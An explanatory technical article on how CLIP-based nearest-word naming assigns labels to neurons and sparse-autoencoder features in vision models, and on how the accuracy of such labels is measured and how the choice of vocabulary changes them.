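# How nearest-word naming with CLIP mislabels the features of vision models

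## How does a feature in a vision model get its name from a word list?

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and computes something from it, usually a guess at what the image shows. The image passes through a series of layers, each of which turns it into a long list of numbers. Each position in a list is a neuron, and the number there for a particular image is the neuron's activation. Some neurons have high activations for dogs and low ones for almost everything else. Others respond to purple, to horizontal stripes, or to things no one has managed to describe. Training determines what each neuron responds to, without anyone designing it, so the finished model comes with no description of its neurons.

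Researchers at first named neurons by looking at the images that activated each one most strongly and writing down what those images had in common. That works for a few dozen neurons but is impractical for a whole network. The second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 neurons. A faster method uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. The researcher supplies a fixed list of words, uses CLIP to score every word against the neuron, and gives the neuron the word with the highest score. This method, called nearest-word naming, takes minutes and needs no human labels, and in its plain form it always produces a word.

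Automatic naming is older than CLIP. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the image regions where a neuron was active with regions that people had labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with concepts such as "cat", "leg" and "black". They gave the neuron the concept with the best overlap if that overlap exceeded a small minimum. Each new concept therefore required more hand-labelling, and a neuron that detected something missing from the labelled images scored badly.

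### CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two halves: an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, and both kinds of vector have the same length, so a program can compare a picture with a phrase directly. The measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x,t)=\frac{x\cdot t}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}$$

The dot product in the numerator multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths makes the value depend only on the angle between them. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

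Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the encoders on 400 million images from the internet and the texts that accompanied them. For each batch of N pairs, the model computes the similarity of every image with every text, which gives N × N numbers. Training raises the N similarities that belong to true pairs and lowers the other N² − N. The batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its true caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

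CLIP's training loss is a cross-entropy over the rows and columns of the similarity table, so it depends only on differences between scores. Adding 0.1 to every similarity in the table leaves the loss unchanged. CLIP therefore learns which of several texts fits an image best, but its training sets no score above which a text counts as a description of the image.

Radford and colleagues used CLIP to classify photos from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos that serves as a standard test. They embedded the ImageNet class names and assigned each photo the name with the highest similarity. The accuracy matched that of the original ResNet-50, although CLIP had used none of the 1.28 million labelled photos that ResNet-50 trained on. Nearest-word naming applies the same step to a neuron instead of a photo. However, the word list may not contain a correct name for the neuron, whereas the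 true class of an ImageNet photo is always on the list.

### Features, probe images and vocabularies

Researchers name two kinds of internal unit this way, both called "features". One is the neuron. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, a neuron in this sense is a whole channel. Each channel produces a map of activations, one for each location, and the naming method reduces that map to a single number per image, usually the mean.

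The other sort is the dictionary feature. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and then any one-word name is wrong for some of them. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that separates such mixtures. It takes an activation vector x from the model and rebuilds it as a sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i a_i(x)\,v_i$$

Here b is a constant offset and the v_i are fixed directions, called decoder vectors. The coefficient a_i(x) is the amount of direction i in the image, and nearly all coefficients are zero for any one image. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and uses one of several methods to keep the number of active coefficients low. A dictionary feature is one of the directions v_i, and its coefficient serves as its activation.

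Dictionaries are usually much bigger than the vectors they rebuild. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) used 8,192 features to rebuild CLIP image vectors of 1,024 numbers. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) used 30,000 features, of which at most 64 could be active for any image. Rao and colleagues point out that sparsity doesn't guarantee that a direction means anything to a person, though they found that it often does.

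To find out what a feature responds to, researchers run a set of pictures, called probe images, through the model. The probe images with the highest activations are the feature's top-activating images. Probe images need no labels, so any large collection will do, but the choice matters. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) studied a model trained on video from a small child's head camera. They probed it with photos of single objects on a white background because these suited an infant's view better than ImageNet does.

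The last component is the vocabulary, the fixed list from which a label must come. A common choice is the 20,000 most frequent English words. *From What to How* used the class names of ImageNet-21k, the larger parent collection of ImageNet, and *Sparse CLIP* (2026) assembled 98,619 words. Changing the vocabulary only requires editing a text file, which was a large part of the method's appeal after the years of pixel-labelling.

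### Matching activations

There are two ways to get a name from these ingredients. The older one, *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), compares the images that activate the feature with the images for which CLIP gives a word a high score.

Take N probe images and M words. CLIP's image encoder turns the images into vectors I_1 to I_N, and its text encoder turns the words into vectors T_1 to T_M. Their dot products fill a matrix P with a row for each image and a column for each word:

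$$P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j$$

A column of P is thus the profile of one word across all the probe images. Next, run the same images through the model under study and record the feature's activation on each. For feature k this gives a list of N numbers, q_k, which is the feature's own profile. The final step compares q_k with every column and keeps the word whose column fits best:

$$\text{label}(k)=\arg\max_m\ \text{sim}(t_m, q_k; P)$$

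"Arg max" means the item with the highest score, not the score itself. The calculation depends on the model under study only through q_k, so that model can have any architecture and training history.

The similarity function determines how well a word fits a feature, and the choice of function greatly affects how often the names are right. The obvious choice is the cosine between q_k and the column. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on the output neurons of ResNet-50, using the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the vocabulary. Each output neuron stands for one class, so the right name is known. Averaged over four sets of probe images, about 10% of the neurons got their exact class name with cosine, compared with about 77% with SoftWPMI, the rule they prefer. SoftWPMI concentrates on the top-activating images and lowers the scores of words that score well for every neuron. They suspect that cosine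 gives too much weight to images on which the neuron is barely active.

The method compares profiles, so it can choose the right word even if no probe image shows the thing the word names. Oikarinen and Weng probed the same output neurons with CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photos with no dogs or birds, and the method still gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons. It also named two heron neurons correctly from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. A feature's name may therefore refer to something that appears in none of the pictures used to choose it, in which case a reader can't check the name against those pictures.

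The tool labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours on the same hardware. Ke and colleagues later applied the tool to the infant model, and *From Colors to Classes* (2025) ran the original code, nearly unchanged, on vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision.

### Matching embeddings

The other method finds a single vector in CLIP's space to represent the feature, rather than comparing profiles. It then looks for the nearest text vector.

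In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) represent a feature by the mean embedding of cropped example images. They retrieve the images that activate the feature most, crop each one to the part that drove the activation, and embed the crops with the image encoder of a CLIP-type model. The cropping removes whatever contributed less than 1% of the strongest contribution. Averaging dampens what differs between crops, mostly background, and keeps what they share. In the ImageNet experiments, about 30 crops were enough for the mean to stabilize. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) lists two other methods, FALCON and WWW, that also use models such as CLIP to match example images with text labels.

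*From What to How* adopts the SemanticLens procedure and spells out the score. With x̄_j for the mean embedding of feature j and t for the embedding of a label, it is

$$s_j(t)=\cos(\bar{x}_j,\,t)-\cos(\bar{x}_j,\,t_{\text{empty}})$$

and the feature receives the label with the highest s_j. A score of this kind, between a feature and a vocabulary entry, is an alignment score. The term subtracted is the feature's similarity to an empty prompt, a text with nothing in it. For a given feature that term is the same whichever label one tries, so it can't change the winner. What it does is move the zero point: a negative score means that the empty text fits the images better than the word does.

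Discover-then-Name gets its vector more cheaply still. Rao and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on CLIP's own image embeddings, so every decoder vector already lies in the space where the word vectors are. A decoder vector is also what the autoencoder would add to its output if that one feature were active and all others silent, which makes it something like the embedding of an image that contains a single concept. If the autoencoder has done its job, they reasoned, this vector should resemble the embedding of a word that CLIP expects in the caption of such an image. So they compare the decoder vector p_c of each feature with the embeddings of the 20,000 words and take the closest:

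$$s_c=\arg\max_{v}\ \cos\big(p_c,\ \mathcal{T}(v)\big)$$

where 𝒯 is the text encoder. (The paper's Equation 4 prints "arg min". Its text says highest cosine similarity, and the text has to be right, since an arg min would name every feature after the word that fits it worst.) The naming step needs no probe images at all. The price is that it works only for dictionaries in CLIP's shared space; a neuron in a ResNet-50 classifier has no decoder vector there to compare.

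Other papers have adopted the recipe within that limit. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it with a different kind of autoencoder, citing the recipe's efficiency. *Sparse CLIP* trains CLIP so that the sparse features respond to text as well as to images. A feature's name is then the vocabulary word that activates it most.

### A small example

Three images and three words are enough to see both routes at work. All the numbers here are invented. Image A shows a car in a street, image B a car parked on a beach, image C a dog in a garden. The vocabulary is "dog", "car" and "beach", and all CLIP vectors have length 1, so that dot products and cosines coincide. The matrix P is:

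| | dog | car | beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (car in a street) | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| B (car on a beach) | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| C (dog in a garden) | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Suppose a feature has activations of 2.0 on A, 1.8 on B and 0.1 on C. The first route uses plain cosine similarity to compare the list (2.0, 1.8, 0.1) with each column of the table. The "car" column scores 0.93, "beach" 0.85 and "dog" 0.64, so the feature gets the name "car".

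The second route, following SemanticLens, averages the vectors of the two top-activating images, A and B. The dot product of that average with a word is the average of the word's two table entries: 0.165 for "dog", 0.275 for "car", and 0.215 for "beach". Dividing the average vector by its length would scale all three scores equally. The name is "car" again. Averaging matters here because image B alone would have given "beach", by 0.27 to 0.26.

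To name a dictionary feature, one would compare its decoder vector with the three word vectors instead of using the table. If the cosines were 0.02, 0.19 and 0.11, the name would again be "car", whereas the misprinted arg min would give "dog".

### What auditors do with the names

A classifier can give the right answer by relying on a spurious feature, one that helps prediction only because it happens to accompany the class in the data. It may recognise waterbirds by the water, or a class of product photos by the seller's watermark. Finding such features before a model goes into use is one of the main jobs of a model audit. A large network has too many features for anyone to study the top-activating images of each one, but an auditor can quickly read or search a few thousand feature labels for words unrelated to the task.

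Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to trace which labelled neurons a ResNet-50 relies on to recognise an ox. One group was labelled "wheel". Wheels are poor evidence for an ox, and the label led to the explanation that the model was using the carts that oxen pull.

Rao and colleagues used feature names to repair a classifier. They trained it on dictionary features using Waterbirds-100, a dataset whose training images show every landbird against land and every waterbird against water, while the test images mix the combinations. They kept only the five strongest features for each class and sorted the ten names by hand into birds and other things. For landbirds the names were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic"; for waterbirds they were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". Deleting the five features without a bird's name raised accuracy on landbirds over water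 from 71.3% to 86.6%, and on waterbirds over land from 57.5% to 71.3%. Accuracy on each of the combinations seen in training fell by about two percentage points.

So names of this kind can be good enough to act on, but the decision about what to delete was based on ten words. A background feature named "heron" would have stayed in. The name "clic" gives no hint of what its feature responds to, and that feature was deleted along with the forest and beach features because "clic" isn't a bird.

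### An argmax always returns a word

The method can produce a name like "clic" even when it works as designed. Suppose a second feature in the invented table has an activation of exactly 1.0 on all three images. It doesn't detect cars, but its cosine scores are 0.96 for "dog", 0.98 for "car" and 0.97 for "beach", so the first route names it "car", with a higher score than the real car feature got. The second route, averaging all three images, gives 0.21, 0.24 and 0.20, so it also names the feature "car". An argmax picks the largest entry, however small the margin, and in a list of 20,000 words one entry is practically always larger than the rest.

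The published examples are similar. Oikarinen and Weng's method named a neuron in the first layer of a ResNet-152 "music", although neither human annotators nor a rival captioning method could find a clear concept in it. Rao and colleagues used a feature named "specified" to show participants in a user study what images with no common theme look like.

Ke and colleagues note that a fixed vocabulary guarantees every neuron a label and that some of the labels may be spurious. They ran a control that gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. When they labelled the infant model from a vocabulary of 30,427 words, slightly under 50% of the object classes in their probe images appeared as the name of at least one neuron. In a copy of the network with random convolution weights, about 28% still did. Some of those matches may be more than luck, because random filters do respond to colour and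 shape, but an untrained network is unlikely to contain detectors for over a quarter of these everyday objects.

A method needs a rule beyond the argmax to leave a feature unnamed. SemanticLens can do this when the feature's best score falls below a threshold, and Oikarinen and Weng describe a cutoff that users of CLIP-Dissect may apply. Discover-then-Name has no such rule, so all 8,192 features get a word.

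## How often are the names wrong, and how is that measured?

The error rate depends heavily on which neurons are checked. A classifier's output neurons are easy to check because their correct names are known. Using ImageNet's validation photos as probe images and the 1,000 class names as the vocabulary, Oikarinen and Weng got the exact name for 95% of ResNet-50's output neurons. They also tested a smaller network, ResNet-18, trained to recognise places, using Network Dissection's hand-labelled images and concept list. They checked only the output neurons whose class was on that list. Their method named 58% of these correctly, compared with 44% for Network Dissection, which relies on the hand labels.

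Hidden neurons, which auditors mostly want to interpret, have no known correct labels to check against. Each output neuron is trained to respond to one nameable class, but hidden neurons are not, so the 95% figure for output neurons doesn't apply to them. Researchers have instead asked people whether the labels fit, compared labels with annotated images, and tested how well a label predicts a feature's activations.

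### Asking people whether a label fits

Oikarinen and Weng drew 50 random neurons from each of five layers in two networks, 500 in all. Two evaluators looked at the ten top-activating images of each neuron and judged whether the label matched. They answered "yes" if it described most of the images well, "maybe" if it fitted about half of them or was too generic or slightly off, and "no" otherwise. Counting these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0 gives an average of 0.655, with large differences between layers:

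| Layer | ResNet-18 (places) | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.805 | 0.815 |
| Block 1 | 0.635 | 0.670 |
| Block 2 | 0.635 | 0.550 |
| Block 3 | 0.410 | 0.640 |
| Block 4 | 0.695 | 0.695 |

The first layer is the easiest to describe, probably because many of its neurons respond to plain colours, which have common names. The middle layers are the hardest.

The average of 0.655 is not the share of labels that are right, because a layer would score 0.5 if half its labels were perfect and half useless, but also if every label were a "maybe". The two evaluators gave the same answer for 68.4% of the neurons and opposite answers ("yes" and "no") for only 2.4%, so most of the uncertainty is about labels that are roughly right.

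To get a more objective measure, Oikarinen and Weng then paid crowd workers to rate the labels of up to 200 random neurons per layer. For each label, three workers rated how well it described the ten images that most activated the neuron, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.57, and the layer averages ranged from 3.33 to 3.90.

The real labels' average of 3.57 indicates mild approval, but random words from the vocabulary, assigned to ten neurons per layer as a control, averaged 2.61. The real labels beat the random ones by less than one point on a scale from 1 to 5. A careful rater should strongly disagree with nearly all random words, which would put their average close to 1. Oikarinen and Weng attribute the high random-word score to noise in the ratings. If some workers clicked carelessly, their answers pulled both averages towards the middle and the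 true gap is wider than the measured one, though the study gives no way to work out by how much.

### Asking about the images before the name

A rating in these studies can be low because the label is wrong or because the images have nothing in common for a label to describe. Rao and colleagues separated these causes in a user study of Discover-then-Name. For each feature, participants saw the assigned word and twelve images, the top four from each of three datasets. They first rated whether the images shared a recognisable concept. Then they rated whether the word described that concept, and could answer "not applicable" if they had found none.

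The study covered 15 dictionary features and, for comparison, nine neurons from CLIP's image vector named with CLIP-Dissect. To choose the features, the researchers ranked all 8,192 in the dictionary by alignment score and drew five at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle 4,192 and five from the bottom 2,000. They circulated the survey internally and received 22 responses.

Both ratings were lower for features with lower alignment scores. Features whose vectors lay close to their words tended to have coherent images and fitting names, while the lowest-scoring group did poorly even on coherence. Dictionary features were rated higher overall than neurons, but the two were named by different methods, so the gap in name ratings could reflect the method as well as the kind of feature. Some features had coherent images but bad names, and Rao and colleagues suspect this is because the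 vocabulary is finite and contains only single words.

Fifteen features, fewer than 0.2% of the dictionary, are enough to suggest that the score carries information about quality, but far too few to estimate how many of the 8,192 names are wrong.

### Comparing names with annotated attributes

Rao and colleagues also ran a test without raters, using SUN Attributes, a set of scene photos annotated with 102 attributes. They used the attributes as the vocabulary, named every dictionary feature from it, and dropped the features with poor alignment. Features that received the same name became one unit, with the highest activation among them as its value. A threshold for each attribute, set on separate images, turned this value into a yes or no. The result is a list of predicted attributes for every photo, which can be compared with the annotated list using the Jaccard index:

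$$J=\frac{\text{attributes on both lists}}{\text{attributes on at least one list}}$$

The index averaged 18.3% over photos. CLIP retrieval, which skips the autoencoder and compares the photo's embedding directly with each attribute's text embedding, scored 22.0%. The reported score for an earlier method in a similar setting was 15.7%.

None of these numbers is high. CLIP's own scores agree poorly with the annotators on this dataset, at 22.0, so most of the shortfall in the 18.3 doesn't come from naming the features. Using named features lowers the result by a further 3.7 points. The test is also weak evidence about names drawn from 20,000 words, because choosing among 102 attributes selected for scene photos is much easier.

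### The images that raters never see

All the human studies above showed people only the top-activating images. Oikarinen and Weng sampled more widely for some of their most interpretable neurons, taking images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of activations. The labels fitted the top 0.1% quite well. Many images from the top 1% and 5% showed things only loosely related to the label, although colour labels fitted better. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because an object that appears in one probe image in a thousand can't fill the top 5%. But the neuron is still active on those other images, and its label doesn't describe them.

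*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) gives a fuller count of such cases. Its labels come from a reasoning program and a large knowledge base rather than from CLIP, but the check works for labels of any origin. For each label of the 64 neurons in a scene classifier's last hidden layer, the researchers collected Google Images results. They then measured how often the neuron was active on images that showed the labelled thing and on images that didn't.

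One neuron labelled "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway, was active on 95.5% of the images of central reservations, but also on 85.0% of the images without one. Counting only activations above 40% of the neuron's maximum lowered the second figure to 19.7%, and a 60% cutoff lowered it to 2.9%. Requiring several neurons with the same label to be active at the same time also reduced false activations. One neuron labelled "skyscraper" was active on 54.9% of the images without a skyscraper, but it and two others with that label were all active on only 29.1% of those images, and on 95.4% of the images with a skyscraper.

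The paper treats these percentages as error margins. A neuron labelled "buffet" passed 20% of its maximum on 12.4% of the images without a buffet, and the paper concludes that a detection at this level is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. That doesn't follow, because it ignores how rare buffets are. If one image in 100 shows a buffet, then among 100 images the neuron responds to at most one buffet and to about twelve images without one, so more than nine detections in ten are wrong. The margin was also too low for this neuron, as the 12.4% rose to 25.8% on a separate set of annotated scenes. For most other concepts in that comparison, the figure at this cutoff fell.

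### Precision and recall of a label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a common notation for tests of this kind. Let A be the set of probe images on which a feature is active, for instance those with the highest 5% of its activations. Let C be the set of probe images that show what the label names. Then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|C|},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}$$

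where the bars count images. Recall is the share of the activating images that show the concept. Precision is the share of the images showing the concept that activate the feature. IoU, short for intersection over union, is the same quantity as the Jaccard index and penalises both kinds of mismatch. These definitions treat the label as a prediction of when the feature will be active. Some papers treat the feature as a detector of the label instead, which swaps the meanings of precision and recall; *Error-margin Analysis* is one of them.

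The paper illustrates the difference with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the dogs and the cat, so its right name is "pet".

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision because every dog and cat activates it. IoU is the only one of the three measures that ranks "pet" above all the other names.

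Showing people a feature's top-activating images and asking whether the label fits in effect measures recall. The ratings of CLIP-Dissect labels and Rao and colleagues' question about names both do this. Such a study can't detect a label that is too broad, because raters never see the images that fit the label but don't strongly activate the feature.

This is a serious gap for someone looking for spurious features. In an invented set of 1,000 probe images, 40 show horses. Ten of the horse photos carry a seller's watermark, no other photo does, and a feature responds only to that watermark. The label "horse" has a recall of 10/10, and raters who see the ten top-activating images will correctly approve it, since all ten show a horse. Its precision is only 10/40, because the feature is inactive on the other 30 horse photos, and its IoU is also 0.25. The label "watermark" would score 1 on all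 three measures.

Researchers keep measuring recall because it takes only ten images per feature, while precision and IoU require knowing which of the other probe images show the concept. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used a measure sensitive to both kinds of error.

### Spoiling a good label on purpose

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which measures are reliable by taking concepts known to fit a neuron, corrupting the concepts' image labels, and checking whether the score fell. In the missing-labels test, each image that shows the concept loses its label with probability one half. This imitates a name that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. In the extra-labels test, random images that don't show the concept gain the label until about twice as many images have it as before, which imitates a name that is too broad.

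A measure notices the damage to a neuron's concept if its score drops by more than 0.001, after rescaling so that the measure runs from 0 to 1. The researchers ran both tests in eight settings with vision and language models, covering hidden and output neurons among others. The table gives the average share of neurons for which six of the 18 measures noticed the damage:

| Measure | Missing labels noticed | Extra labels noticed |
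|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Recall's 0.0% follows from its definition. Adding labels enlarges C and leaves A unchanged, so their overlap, and therefore recall, cannot shrink. Precision has a similar problem when labels are removed. Removing half of them at random removes, on average, the same proportion of C and of its overlap with A, so precision stays about the same, and chance alone lowers it for roughly half the neurons.

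Accuracy, the share of images on which the label and feature are both present or both absent, is a poor measure because most concepts are rare. Suppose a concept appears in one image in 1,000 and matches the feature perfectly. Adding its label to an equal number of other images at random lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%, but it lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5 however rare the concept is. This problem with accuracy matters especially for dictionary features, because they are trained to be active on few images.

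Correlation compares the actual activations with the labels, without reducing the activations to on or off. For a rare concept that matches its feature perfectly, doubling the number of positive labels lowers the correlation from 1 to about 0.71. Five of the 18 measures passed both tests: correlation, IoU, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Because random errors may not resemble the mistakes that naming methods make, the researchers repeated the extra-labels test on the 1,000 output neurons of a vision transformer. This time they replaced each class with the next broader category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. Recall again detected none of the replacements, while correlation detected 99.6%.

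Another test was whether the measures rank right names above wrong ones for neurons with a known meaning. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and guessing scores about 0, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81, precision 0.80 and recall 0.67. Most of these neurons were output neurons, so the order of the measures may differ for hidden neurons.

Cosine similarity was a close second in this ranking, at 0.87, but it is sensitive to constants added to the activations. In one model the researchers added 1 to every activation, a change that the next layer could cancel out completely. Cosine similarity's score fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other measures' scores didn't change. A large constant activation makes a feature resemble any concept that is present nearly everywhere. Correlation avoids this because it subtracts the averages first.

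### Making test images to order

CoSy, which Kopf and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses an image generator to get around the shortage of annotated pictures. Researchers prompt the generator with the label, then compare the feature's activations on the generated pictures with those on ordinary dataset images. One of CoSy's measures is the difference between the two average activations. The other, AUC, is the chance that a randomly picked generated image activates the feature more strongly than a randomly picked ordinary one.

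This would show that the label "horse" in the invented example is wrong, because generated horses would presumably have no watermark and so would not activate the feature. The method also doesn't depend on the images that produced the label, so an accidental match among a few probe images has little influence.

CoSy is much worse at catching names that are too narrow, as Oikarinen and colleagues explain. If a neuron responds to all cats and its label is "black cat", the generated images of black cats activate it strongly and the label scores well. CoSy compares these with ordinary images, which it treats as not showing the concept. Some of them may show it, so labels can be missing from the start. CoSy's two measures hardly react to missing labels, which makes them suitable for this kind of data but also causes them to overlook names that are too narrow. In the missing-labels test, CoSy's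 form of AUC detected the missing labels for 52.8% of neurons, and the difference in average activation detected them for 59.8%.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining two tests that need few resources and have opposite weaknesses. Generated images can estimate a label's precision, and human ratings of top-activating images can estimate its recall. The F1-score combines the two, so a label must do well on both to score high.

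### Predicting activations from a description

An accurate description of a feature should let someone predict where the feature will be active. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used this idea to score sparse autoencoders for vision. They cut each image into a grid of 16 patches and had a captioning model describe every patch. A language model read the captions and activations from five top-activating images and described what the feature seemed to respond to. The language model then received only the captions of ten other images, five top-activating and five random, and used its description to predict the activation on each patch. A feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

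The researchers tested 27 combinations of autoencoder type, vision model and dataset, and the mean scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Every autoencoder reconstructed its model's activation vectors well, accounting for at least 89% of their variance, but words could predict the features only modestly, and in some cases hardly at all. The scores do depend on what the captions contain. In one configuration, the mean fell from 0.35 to −0.01 when the researchers shuffled the captions.

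A small survey also compared the language model's scores with people's for two features, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). People and the model seem to agree to some extent, but the interval is too wide to say how closely.

Another measure of quality, a monosemanticity score based on how similar a feature's activating images are to one another, did not correlate strongly with the prediction score. So an autoencoder whose features each activate on similar-looking images doesn't necessarily have features that a short description can predict.

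These scores are limited evidence about names for two reasons. First, they don't measure nearest-word naming directly, because the language model wrote free descriptions. Second, half the test images are top-activating and half are random, and with this kind of sampling, correlation detected extra labels for only 60% of neurons. Scoring individual patches may reduce the sampling bias, since a top-activating image also contains patches where the feature is inactive. Chiaburu and colleagues want evaluation to rely more on human annotation. They cite a 2026 study by Klotz and colleagues that compared autoencoder features with annotated concepts in bird photos and in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

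### A wrong name or no single meaning?

A feature can get a bad score because it has a clear meaning but the wrong name, or because it has no clear meaning and no word would be right. A better name solves only the first problem, so an auditor can't decide what to do about a feature from a bad score alone.

In the early layers of their networks, Oikarinen and Weng found neurons that had a describable function but got the wrong name. One was probably responding to stripes, and the method called it "zebra". Another responded to white backgrounds, which its label missed entirely. They also found a neuron, named "music", that seems to have no clear concept to name. They say that many of the poor matches in their study of 500 neurons came from neurons with no simple description, so the naming method accounts for only part of the shortfall from a perfect score.

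People looking at the images can make the same mistake as CLIP. Both the method and the human annotators gave the name "underwater" to a neuron that probably responds to blue. Underwater pictures are blue, so the top-activating images fit both names, and a panel of raters would have approved either. Testing the neuron on blue images taken on land would show which name is right, but the ten images that raters see are unlikely to include any.

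A feature with several meanings falls between the two cases. Oikarinen and colleagues treat such a feature as an "or" of concepts. If a feature responds to every cat and every car, and to each equally often, the label "cat" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. The label is accurate but leaves out half of what the feature responds to. "Cat or car" would be fully correct, but a vocabulary of single words doesn't contain it. Oikarinen and Weng tried joining pairs of words for a few neurons and called the results promising but inconsistent.

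A low prediction score for an autoencoder feature is ambiguous in the same way. The feature may have no consistent meaning, but the score may also come from a vague caption, a poor description or a bad prediction. Chiaburu and colleagues note that these errors compound, so one can't attribute a low score to the feature alone. Even a long search for a fitting name can't show that none exists, because it rules out only the names tried.

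## What happens when the right word is not in the list?

Some features have a good name that isn't in the vocabulary. The argmax covers only the words in the list, so it returns the word that would have come second, and nothing in the output shows that a better name is missing.

When the right word is not in the list, the closest remaining word is usually related to it. In CLIP's training data, the caption of a bridge photo may also name the city or the river, and training moves all of those words closer to pictures of bridges. If the list lacks "bridge", the closest word is likely to name something else in the same pictures or captions.

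### Bridges and trees

Rao and colleagues showed with dictionary features from CLIP that a feature's name depends on which words are in the list. Two features were both named "bridge" from a list of 20,000 single words, but one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each feature got the matching phrase. When they instead removed "bridge", the names changed to "prague" and "lisbon". Prague has a prominent arch bridge, and Lisbon has a prominent suspension bridge.

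A second pair of features shared the name "tree". Adding phrases to the word list changed their names to "christmas tree" and "tree in field", while removing "tree" from the list changed them to "ornaments" and "branches".

Throughout the experiment the features and their top-activating images stayed the same, and only the text file changed. Invented cosines show how one set of scores can produce all three results for the bridges:

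| | Feature 1 (arch bridges) | Feature 2 (suspension bridges) |
|---|---|---|
| bridge | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| prague | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| lisbon | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| arch bridge | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| suspension bridge | 0.26 | 0.35 |

With only the first three words in the list, nearest-word naming labels both features "bridge". Removing "bridge" from those three changes the labels to "prague" and "lisbon". With all five entries in the list, the features are labeled with the two phrases.

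Removing the top-scoring word from the list cannot raise the best score, and here it lowers feature 1's from 0.30 to 0.26. But someone who starts with the shorter list never sees the 0.30, and can't tell from 0.26 alone that a better word is missing, because 0.26 may be a good score for another feature.

"Prague" and "lisbon" are worse names than "bridge", but they preserve a difference that is lost when "bridge" is used. This helps only readers who also look at the images. An auditor who reads just the names might conclude that a classifier using feature 1 has learned to recognise a city. A list without the word "watermark" can mislead an auditor about a watermark feature in the same way.

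Some of Rao and colleagues' other names may be substitutes of this kind. Their scene classifier recognised a glacier partly through features named "alps" and "everest". Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model also judges a scene by how it looks. But the features may respond to snowy mountains, for which the list has no single word.

The researchers picked the two pairs as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often substitution happens. Measuring that requires many features whose right names are known.

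### The same neurons with different lists

Oikarinen and Weng labelled the 1,000 output neurons of ResNet-50 with several vocabularies, using ImageNet's validation photos as probe images each time. Most of the vocabularies lack many of the exact class names, so the researchers measured how close each label came to the true name. They converted both to vectors with a sentence encoder, a language model that gives texts with similar meanings nearby vectors, and calculated the cosine between the two. They also did this with CLIP's text encoder. Broden, in the first row, is the hand-labelled image collection that Network Dissection uses.

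| Vocabulary | Similarity, sentence encoder | Similarity, CLIP text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Broden's labels | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 3,000 common words | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| 20,000 common words | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet class names | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row makes the method look better than it is, because the list contains the correct name for every neuron and no other words. It has no words for the snow, leashes or kennels that might appear around a dog. Nobody can draw up such a list for a hidden neuron without already knowing the neuron's name.

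Exact matches also raise the 0.97 average, because identical texts have a cosine of 1. With this list, 95% of the neurons got their exact class name, so the other 5% must average about 0.49 to give the reported 0.9746. A wrong class name is therefore, on average, about as far from the truth as a typical label from the 20,000-word list.

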